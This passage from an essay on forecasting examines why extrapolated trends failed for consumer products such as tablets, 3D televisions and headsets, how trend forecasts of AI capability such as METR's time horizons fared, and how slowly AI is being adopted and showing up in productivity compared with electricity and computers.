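Neither study shows how to tell a future success from a failure. Woo and Magee's products were all successes, and Golder and Tellis could calculate an average time to take-off only from products that took off. Golder and Tellis's rule for spotting a take-off worked in over 90% of their product categories, which suggests that nearly all of them took off. A random sample of new products would include many that never did. Predictions their model made at launch missed the date of take-off by an average of 1.9 years, but this is of little use for a product that never takes off, like the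 Picturephone.

### The slump after early growth

Products that take off usually slump later. In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis examined ten household products, from washing machines to DVD players, in 19 countries, using sales data up to 2008. They counted a slump when sales stayed down for at least two years and fell at least 10% below an earlier peak. Of 156 cases in which a product had taken off in a country, 148 had a slump. The slumps began about nine years after take-off, when roughly 30% of households owned the product, and sales fell by 29% at the lowest point.

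Sales recovered to their old peak in 120 of the 148 cases, after an average of eight years. If a product's sales grow 20% a year to a peak of one million units, extending that growth for eight more years gives a forecast of 4.3 million, but a product with a slump of average length will only just have returned to one million. Extending the decline from halfway through the slump will give a forecast that is too low.

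The 95% figure depends partly on a lenient definition, since most products will have two bad years in a row over several decades. Requiring a 20% fall and a full recovery, as some earlier researchers did, cuts the share to 46%, which still means a large and lasting fall in nearly half the cases.

Chandrasekaran and Tellis compared three explanations for sales slumps. Slumps in kitchen and laundry products tended to begin during economic downturns. Slumps in information and entertainment products tended to begin when sales passed from enthusiasts to ordinary buyers, who want different things, rather than during downturns. Both groups were more likely to slump when inventors were patenting important improvements, perhaps because buyers were waiting for the next version. But for information and entertainment products, such patenting also made recovery more likely, so forecasters can't use it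 to predict which way sales will move.

IDC repeatedly blamed disappointing headset sales on the economy, but downturns had no significant effect on the information and entertainment products in this study (DVD players, personal computers, videotape recorders and video cameras). It is at least as plausible that headset sales fell because the market shifted from enthusiasts to a less interested public.

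Chandrasekaran and Tellis started from take-off, partly to avoid products that had failed, and dropped any case with less than ten years of data. The 81% recovery rate therefore applies to products that had already reached a mass market. Even among those, recovery was less common for electronics (61% of all cases) than for kitchen and laundry products (86%). By the end of the data, sales of DVD players had recovered in only one of the ten countries where they had slumped. Tablets sold fewer units in 2025 than in 2017, so a slump in consumer electronics can also turn out to be the end of growth.

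### Who gains from a high number?

One possible reason forecasters so often missed these frictions is that many of them gained from optimism. IDC, Gartner and DisplaySearch sold research to companies in the markets they forecast, and a report on a market of 64 million sets is easier to sell than one on a fad. AT&T wanted customers for the Picturephone. Tesla began selling its "full self-driving" option the same month Musk promised the trip to New York. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that Brooks also keeps a list of predictions by executives of car companies that were developing self-driving technology.

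The same incentive applies to company plans that reach the press. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wants to go from about 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. That would be a fivefold increase in 14 months, whereas Waymo's California rides grew 50% in a year. New cities could absorb many of the cars, and Waymo has raised $21 billion this year to pay for expansion. But the plan reflects the company's intentions rather than a neutral estimate of demand.

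Published forecasts can run high even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose five firms forecast sales of 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160 million, and actual sales are 100 million. The average forecast is correct, but if journalists quote the most striking figure, the public will read 160 million. The voice search forecast spread in a similar way, as people repeated the number without its conditions.

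Incentives can't explain every miss, because some companies that stood to gain from a product forecast far too low. Motorola hoped to sell mobile phones and knew as much about them as anyone. AT&T also stood to gain from mobile service, although it had a large landline business to protect. Sheth and Sisodia called the mobile phone a "rare instance" of a technology that people had wildly underestimated. BloombergNEF sells research on clean energy, and its forecasts for electric cars were too low. An honest analyst who extends two years of fast growth will also produce a high forecast. Separating bias from ordinary error would require comparing forecasters with and without a stake, on the same question and at the same date, and none of these cases includes such a comparison.

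### Where simple extrapolation did well

Simple extrapolation worked best under the conditions in the table. Most of the conditions about buyers are based on anecdotes and might not hold for a different choice of products.

| Condition | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is about unit cost and has a long record behind it | Farmer and Lafond's backtest on 53 technologies, all of which became cheaper | Sample |
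| The product has already taken off | Golder and Tellis on the jump that linear forecasts miss | Sample, apparently almost all successes |
| The forecast ends before the usual slump | Chandrasekaran and Tellis, who found an average of nine years between take-off and slump | Sample, without failures |
| The product works with what buyers already own | Mobile phones and electric cars, against the Picturephone and 3D television | Stories |
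| The count measures use, and not a feature that comes with something else | 3D television and phone-based headset viewers | Stories |
| Buyers don't have to give up a satisfactory older product | E-books | Story |
| The product needs no new permission or legal responsibility | Driverless cars | Story |

A forecast can meet the conditions on timing and still be wrong. IDC's 2013 tablet forecast was far too high, even though tablets had taken off almost at once and the forecast looked only four years ahead, well within the average of nine.

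## How have trend forecasts of AI capability done?

Since early 2025, forecasts that extended the long-run trend in AI capability have mostly been too low because AI test scores rose faster than before. Tablet and headset forecasts, by contrast, failed because sales stopped growing. Some forecasters expected more AI progress than occurred, and models with high scores fall short on much ordinary work.

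### METR's time horizon

Much of the evidence comes from one chart, on which the evaluation group METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the success rate, which falls as tasks get longer.

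Suppose a model succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks (67%) and 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks (80%). Its time horizon is four hours at a 50% success rate but one hour at 80%, so forecasters have to specify the success rate.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The horizon is also an average over uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

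### What the 2025 line predicted

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

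The two reports are twenty months apart. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown about sevenfold, from 50 minutes to six hours. The actual figure is four and a half times the six-hour projection. A linear forecast would have done far worse. The horizon had risen by about eight minutes a year since 2019, which would put it at just over an hour in November 2026. OpenAI's o3 passed that in April 2025, with a horizon of nearly two hours.

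Progress had already sped up by the summer of 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table starts from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 and extends it to November 2026 at each of these rates.

| Rate extended from August 2025 | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
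|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate | 210 days | 11 hours |
| 2024 rate | 185 days | 13 hours |
| 2025 rate | 135 days | 25 hours |
| METR's measurement | | up to 27 hours |

Naive extrapolation of the most recent trend came very close to the outcome. Extrapolating from the longer record gave a forecast less than half the outcome. The comparison is a little rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

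Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster trend held, and gave a 60% chance that the horizon would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. About five weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. That judgment may have been premature, because the Opus 4.6 estimate had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and November's figure of 27 hours is only slightly above her January median.

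The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could become anything from 12 to 62. It would shift the 2025 figures too, so it would hardly change the growth rate. The analyst could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could change the doubling time.

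Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth on METR's chart may have been easier for this reason, but the growth since March 2025 was not, because the leading horizon was already 50 minutes by then.

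### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he compared his and others' forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

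| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
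| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open maths problem | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | apparently September 2026, pending formal validation |

Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most, so other groups missed by more. The worst forecast in the review was on maths. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers expected AI to need about 30 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. Todd says AI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, less than two years later, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

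His 2025 article also gave "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026. By his own count, about three were on track and three or four were too low. He explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he had thought of benchmark progress as linear when it was closer to exponential.

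An exponential trend fits only low benchmark scores, because a score of 60% cannot double. A logistic curve, on which the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor each year, is more suitable. Models scored 2% on FrontierMath near the end of 2024, then 24% when OpenAI announced o3, and about 41% at the end of 2025. A forecaster who started from 24% would have seen the odds roughly double in 2025 and predicted 60% for the end of 2026. One who started from 2% would have predicted 96%. Both forecasts use a logistic curve, but the 96% forecast was much closer.

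Todd's rule is that when company leaders expect something in six months, it will arrive in six to 18 months. The rule describes an 18-month period when AI progressed unusually fast, so it may not hold when progress slows. It would have failed badly for Musk's cross-country Tesla drive, which took nearly eight times as long as he had said.

The date of the review also favours Todd's conclusion. In October 2026 he could already count a December forecast as too low if AI had passed it, but he could not yet count one as too high. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* found the same distortion on Metaculus. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion in frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The benchmark results don't depend on this bias, because the FrontierMath score was already nearly three times his forecast with three months to go.

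### Does OpenAI's restated revenue matter?

*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, October 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion. News outlets had reported $70 billion in September. The higher figure was OpenAI's attempt to show investors what its revenue would be under Anthropic's accounting method, which treats sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

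Todd's $100 billion total is from July, before anyone reported the $70 billion, so the restatement does not directly affect it. The total may still mix the two accounting methods. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $65 billion in September. If OpenAI's method reduced that by the same proportion as it reduced OpenAI's own figure, Anthropic would have had about $46 billion. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $96 billion, still above the superforecasters' $90 billion with almost three months left. The choice of method could change the month the companies passed the superforecasters' forecast, but that forecast was too low either way.

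### Forecasts that were closer, or too high

AI progress can beat almost every forecast and still fall short of the boldest one. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario in February 2026 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, preliminary analysis with more data suggested 75%. Changes that take a year in the scenario would take about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 16 months at 75%.

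The single percentage combines very uneven results. *AI 2027* forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

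The result for time horizons depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress on METR's 80% horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project published, which contained an error. The method of averaging matters too. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories of prediction for their headline figure. Averaging across individual predictions, which they think is the worse measure, gives 75%.

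Companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for correct answers, and Greenblatt had also thought there were reasonable arguments that this could produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon little more than a quarter as long.

Some forecasts were about right. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

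| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
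| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents' median forecast was within one or two points on FrontierMath and close on RE-Bench, but 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI thinks one reason for the Cybench miss is that some respondents expected the test to be hard instead of extrapolating trends. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was only slightly closer than a forecast of no change would have been. Respondents also expected a surge in public concern that didn't happen, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

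Revenue was the largest underestimate, even though these respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. Many extrapolated from revenue doubling or tripling each year. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given $19 billion, but actual revenue grew 4.8 times.

These results are compatible with Todd's. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, while respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected 40% for the end of 2025. The respondents were closer to the actual result partly because they expected faster progress than the panels Todd reviewed, and partly because they were forecasting only one year ahead.

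The State of AI Report has a longer but less relevant record, because many of its forecasts are about deals, laws and companies rather than capability. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, which is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. In an analysis of the forecasts up to 2024, those about research scored 63% with half credit, against 38% for both investment and geopolitics. The ten forecasts from 2025 included only two full hits. The report grades its own forecasts, but it publishes a reason for each verdict. It says its misses were mostly about timing, which fits Fye and colleagues' finding that people predict events better than dates.

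### Why the trend got steeper

Progress sped up mainly where a computer can check the answer. In a study of several capability measures, Epoch AI found acceleration on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can test programs automatically, so companies can run reinforcement learning on huge numbers of problems without paying people to mark them. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark it ran without giving models external tools. Companies had not aimed their recent training at that setup, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect most changes of pace.

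Todd's 2025 article listed four sources of AI progress. They were reinforcement learning, pretraining (in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text), more computing time for the model to reason before it answers, and better software that gives the model tools. Each can raise scores on its own, so the trend could continue even if one stalled. Todd predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

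Spending also rose quickly, as revenue growth and investors gave AI companies more money for chips and research. A single bigger training run probably doesn't explain the faster progress of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated, with wide uncertainty, that by early 2026 no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Companies could still spend more on reinforcement learning and experiments.

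Part of this gain might be temporary. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by raising its total computing power only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the total, another tenfold increase would require more than five times as much computing power overall. This suggests that progress will slow at some point, but it had not slowed by November 2026, when METR's doubling time was shorter than in 2025.

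AI may also be speeding up its own development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study, published in November, suggesting that AI might have doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic. If that is right, a trend line fitted to the years before 2025 would be too low because data from those years could not reflect the speedup.

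### Do benchmarks overstate how useful AI is?

The main objection to these trends is that test scores may be a poor measure of how well a model does ordinary work. Epoch AI's staff tested models on tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

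Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A forecaster who relied on the index would have missed this 17-point difference. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

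Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Test designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to match what a job requires. They prefer tasks that a computer can grade. Companies also sometimes train their models for a particular test. METR adds that its own tasks suit people with no prior knowledge of a project, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can do roughly what a new hire could do in a day, which may be much less than an experienced employee gets done.

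*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap from reports by OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios partly reflect Naam's method, which converts scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons instead of using METR's own measurements.

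A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmark, if both were improving at the same rate. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, so the delay may be getting longer. Four months is a short period, though, and the mix of tasks that employees give AI probably changes as it improves.

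Other measures of practical work start low and rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, that AI completes at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. Forecasters who treated benchmark scores as a measure of finished work would have greatly overestimated this share, but they would have been right that it was rising fast.

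METR's November update included harder-to-grade work, asking models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the results useful, but the newest models were "borderline above the bar", while those a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so forecasters don't yet have a reliable trend to extrapolate.

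## How much should slow adoption push back AI timelines?

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to change the economy later than its abilities alone would suggest. It is a much weaker reason to expect those abilities to arrive late, because a model can learn a task whether or not anyone buys the model. The overly bold forecasts made about tablets and headsets are therefore a better reason to doubt forecasts of AI's economic effects than forecasts of its abilities.

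### Four dates

The forecast "AI will do companies' accounts by 2030" could refer to any of four dates. The capability date is when an AI system can do the task to a stated standard. The product date is when a company sells a tool that does it reliably enough for customers. The wide-use date is when at least half of the firms or people who do the task use AI for it. The economic date is when the effect appears in statistics such as output per worker.

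Suppose a model passes a demanding accounting test in 2027, a software company builds the model into a product in 2028, half of firms rely on it by 2034, and economists detect the economic gain in 2038. A forecast of 2030 would be three years too late for passing the test and eight years too early for the detected gain.

Each date also needs a threshold, such as METR's 50% or 80% success rate for the capability date. If a firm counts as an AI user as soon as one employee opens a chatbot, half of firms will be users long before half of employees are.

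### How long did earlier technologies take?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives the most quoted estimate of the delay. It covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, covered 31 technologies, including newer ones in computing and clean energy, in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

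Adding 45 years to the date of an AI breakthrough would be a mistake, because that figure measures how long a technology took to reach a country, not how long half of that country's firms took to use it. The average also includes the countries that got the technology last. According to Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), the average lag was 130 years for spindles, which the data date to 1779, and 110 years for ships. Both studies also found that newer technologies spread faster than old ones. Forecasters of AI adoption by American firms in the 2030s should therefore expect a lag much shorter than 45 years.

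The more useful finding is that poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them, according to research quoted by Marginal Revolution. The World Intellectual Property Organization's paper puts the intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. A technology can therefore be adopted early and still be used little, as AI is in many offices.

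Electric motors are the classic case of a long lag within one rich country, described by the economic historian Paul David in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Yet by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unsigned summary of David's paper, reports that motors reached about half of factory power around 1920, when productivity gains began.

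Factories took about forty years to switch to electric motors because the large gains required redesigning the factory. A steam-powered factory ran every machine from one engine through a system of shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with one large electric motor only saved a little fuel. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required. But that meant a new layout and often a new building, and few owners would scrap a working factory for that. In this case, the capability date was around 1880, the wide-use date was around 1920, and the economic date followed soon afterwards.

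The economist Robert Solow pointed out in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David's explanation for why this was still true in 1990 was that only about 20 years had passed since the first memory chips and microprocessors appeared around 1970, as long as from the light bulb to 1900. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, then faded about a decade later. The payoff therefore began about 25 years after the microprocessor, 15 years sooner than if computers had exactly repeated electricity's history.

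The length of the lag for both computers and electricity depends on the starting date. David's later essay, *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, looks back over forty years of computers in organisations, and counting from those early office machines gives a lag of about 35 years. Bet On It's *Computers, Growth, and Google* dates electricity from Siemens's dynamo of 1866, which makes its lag more than fifty years. Computers' contribution to growth was slow to arrive but not small. The same piece cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who calculated that computing and communications technology contributed more to American growth over 25 years than steam had over a comparable period, and at least as much as electricity.

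### Trying AI and relying on it

Generative AI has reached workers much faster than motors or computers did. The best American figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter. The table's latest results are from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, and its earlier ones are from Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (2026) and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The range for work hours in August 2024 is an early estimate quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

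| | August 2024 | November 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | – | 62% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 40.7% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | 0.5–3.5% | – | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | – | – | 2.2% | 2.1% |

According to Harvard's tracker, AI use at work reached about 44% in a third of the time personal computers took. But the latest survey shows the risk of extending a short trend. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the share of workers using AI rose by 0.75 points a month, which would have brought it to about 47% in August. Instead it fell 4.7 points, back to its November level. Each survey includes about 3,500 workers, and if they were simple random samples, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 2.3 points. However, the respondents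 come from an online panel and August is a holiday month, so one low reading doesn't show that use has peaked.

Users also spend little time with AI. If the 40.5% of workers who use it work average hours, they spend about 13% of their working time using it, or five hours of a 40-hour week, and save about two hours a week.

AI use is even lower when measured by task. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the working paper behind the Washington Center's column, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed and which AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had adoption above 50%, and the highest, reading documents to gather technical information, had 61.3%. If wide use means that half the people who do a task use AI for it, almost every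 task in the American economy is still short of wide use, including many that AI can already do well.

What AI can do only partly predicts who uses it. "Exposure scores", which predict which jobs AI will affect, explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the score. One score predicted 61% use among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, but only 16.8% use AI, probably because they handle private records. Special education teachers use AI about twice as much as common scores predict.

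Bick and colleagues suggest that workers make a one-time effort to learn AI on one task and then extend it to others. Workers with at least six months' experience use AI for more of their tasks than less experienced workers in similar jobs. If learning is the main obstacle, workers should use AI more as they gain experience, even if the models don't improve. Alternatively, keen people may have both started earlier and used AI more, in which case the remaining workers will not follow at the same pace. Bick and colleagues found some support for the learning explanation, since workers whose jobs push them towards AI also use it more at home.

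### Is AI raising productivity yet?

Most companies report little benefit from AI so far. Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, reports that almost 90% of companies use AI but 6% see results, and blames how companies are organised. Apollo's chief economist said in October that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology sector and had not yet shown up in productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026).

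The survey numbers suggest that economists would struggle to detect a productivity gain from AI even if there were one. If workers turned all the time they saved into equally valuable output, productivity would be about 2.1% higher than without AI. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than 0.6 percentage points a year, and American productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next. The real gain is probably smaller, since some workers will use the saved time to go home earlier.

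Comparing industries can pick up an effect that national totals hide. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that industries that use AI more have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the faster growth. Technology companies adopt AI early and were already improving quickly, which would produce the same pattern. They found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and changes in employment.

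The histories of electricity and computers suggest that a technology's economic payoff comes when firms reorganise around it, and that the number of users is a poor guide to when they will. On that view, we would expect the disappointing results of 2026, four years after ChatGPT, whether the payoff is still to come or never comes.

### What carries over from consumer products

Generative AI runs on phones and computers that people already own, so they can start using it without waiting for an old device to wear out. That wait was one of the main obstacles that held back headsets and electric cars. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s had to buy a computer and pay for a slow connection, whereas a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release.

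Adoption still follows an S-curve when people can get access to a product quickly. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months. At that pace, it would have had about 700 million a year later, but it apparently had only 200 million, according to AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They attribute the early surge to curious people who will try anything that gets enough publicity. Extrapolating from the slowdown would also have been misleading, because OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

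Employers can also require their staff to use AI, while nobody could order a household to buy a 3D television. Comparing Europe and the United States, Bick and colleagues found that use is closely linked to whether firms encourage it. Competition adds pressure that households don't face, since a company that refuses a cheaper method can lose its customers to one that adopts it. Through competition, even a few adopters can raise an industry's average productivity. If firms with 10% of an industry's workers become 50% more productive and the others do not change, average productivity rises by 5%. If the improved firms then grow until they employ half of the workers, the total increase is 25%, even though the other firms are no more productive than before.

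However, employees who are required to use AI may not rely on it. They can open a chatbot to satisfy a manager and then do the work as before. Software companies also build AI into products that customers were buying anyway, so a count of "AI users" can mislead, as sales of 3D televisions did. Time spent and tasks completed are safer measures of reliance.

E-books stalled because printed books were good enough, and AI adoption could stall for a similar reason, since for most tasks the alternative is a person who already knows the job. Bick and colleagues cite a study of German workers by Lindenlaub and colleagues (2026), which attributes low AI use in some highly exposed occupations to workers still being better than the AI or to the AI costing too much. But the choice between print and e-books was much the same in 2024 as in 2014, while AI has improved enormously in less time. A ceiling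 on AI use estimated from today's models may therefore soon be too low.

The old obstacles still apply to physical work. No workers reported using AI to drive trucks, collect specimens from patients or prepare treatment areas. Automating those tasks requires robots or vehicles, which firms have to buy, install and insure.

*When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) argues that AI is still a "rounding error in everyday life" because it has given most people few tangible new goods. Lambert, who works on language models and thinks the revolution could take a century, is not writing as a sceptic. This argument helps explain how AI can make historic discoveries in mathematics while many households notice little change.

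### The case for decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known argument for slow effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they predict a large but gradual change.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and firms decide to use them. In the last stage, which they call diffusion, organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of the technology. Each stage has its own speed limit, which is strict where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on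 decades-old statistical techniques. The medical records company Epic built a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

They also argue that the parts of a job that AI speeds up are rarely the parts that hold it back. Suppose a building permit takes ten days to prepare and 90 days to approve. Software that prepares it instantly saves only 10% of the total time. In law, faster drafting may simply lead both sides to file more documents.

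They report that less than 1% of users chose ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, on a given day almost a year after the first one came out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that figure for free users, and 7% for Plus subscribers. Use rose sharply after August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. The adoption lag was real, but a product change quickly removed much of it, so not every lag needs decades of social change to close.

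Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change people's confidence in their thesis. That makes sense for the dates of wide use and economic impact, which the thesis is mostly about. It also means that the thesis is not evidence against a short capability timeline, such as a forecast that AI will be able to do a scientist's work in 2030.

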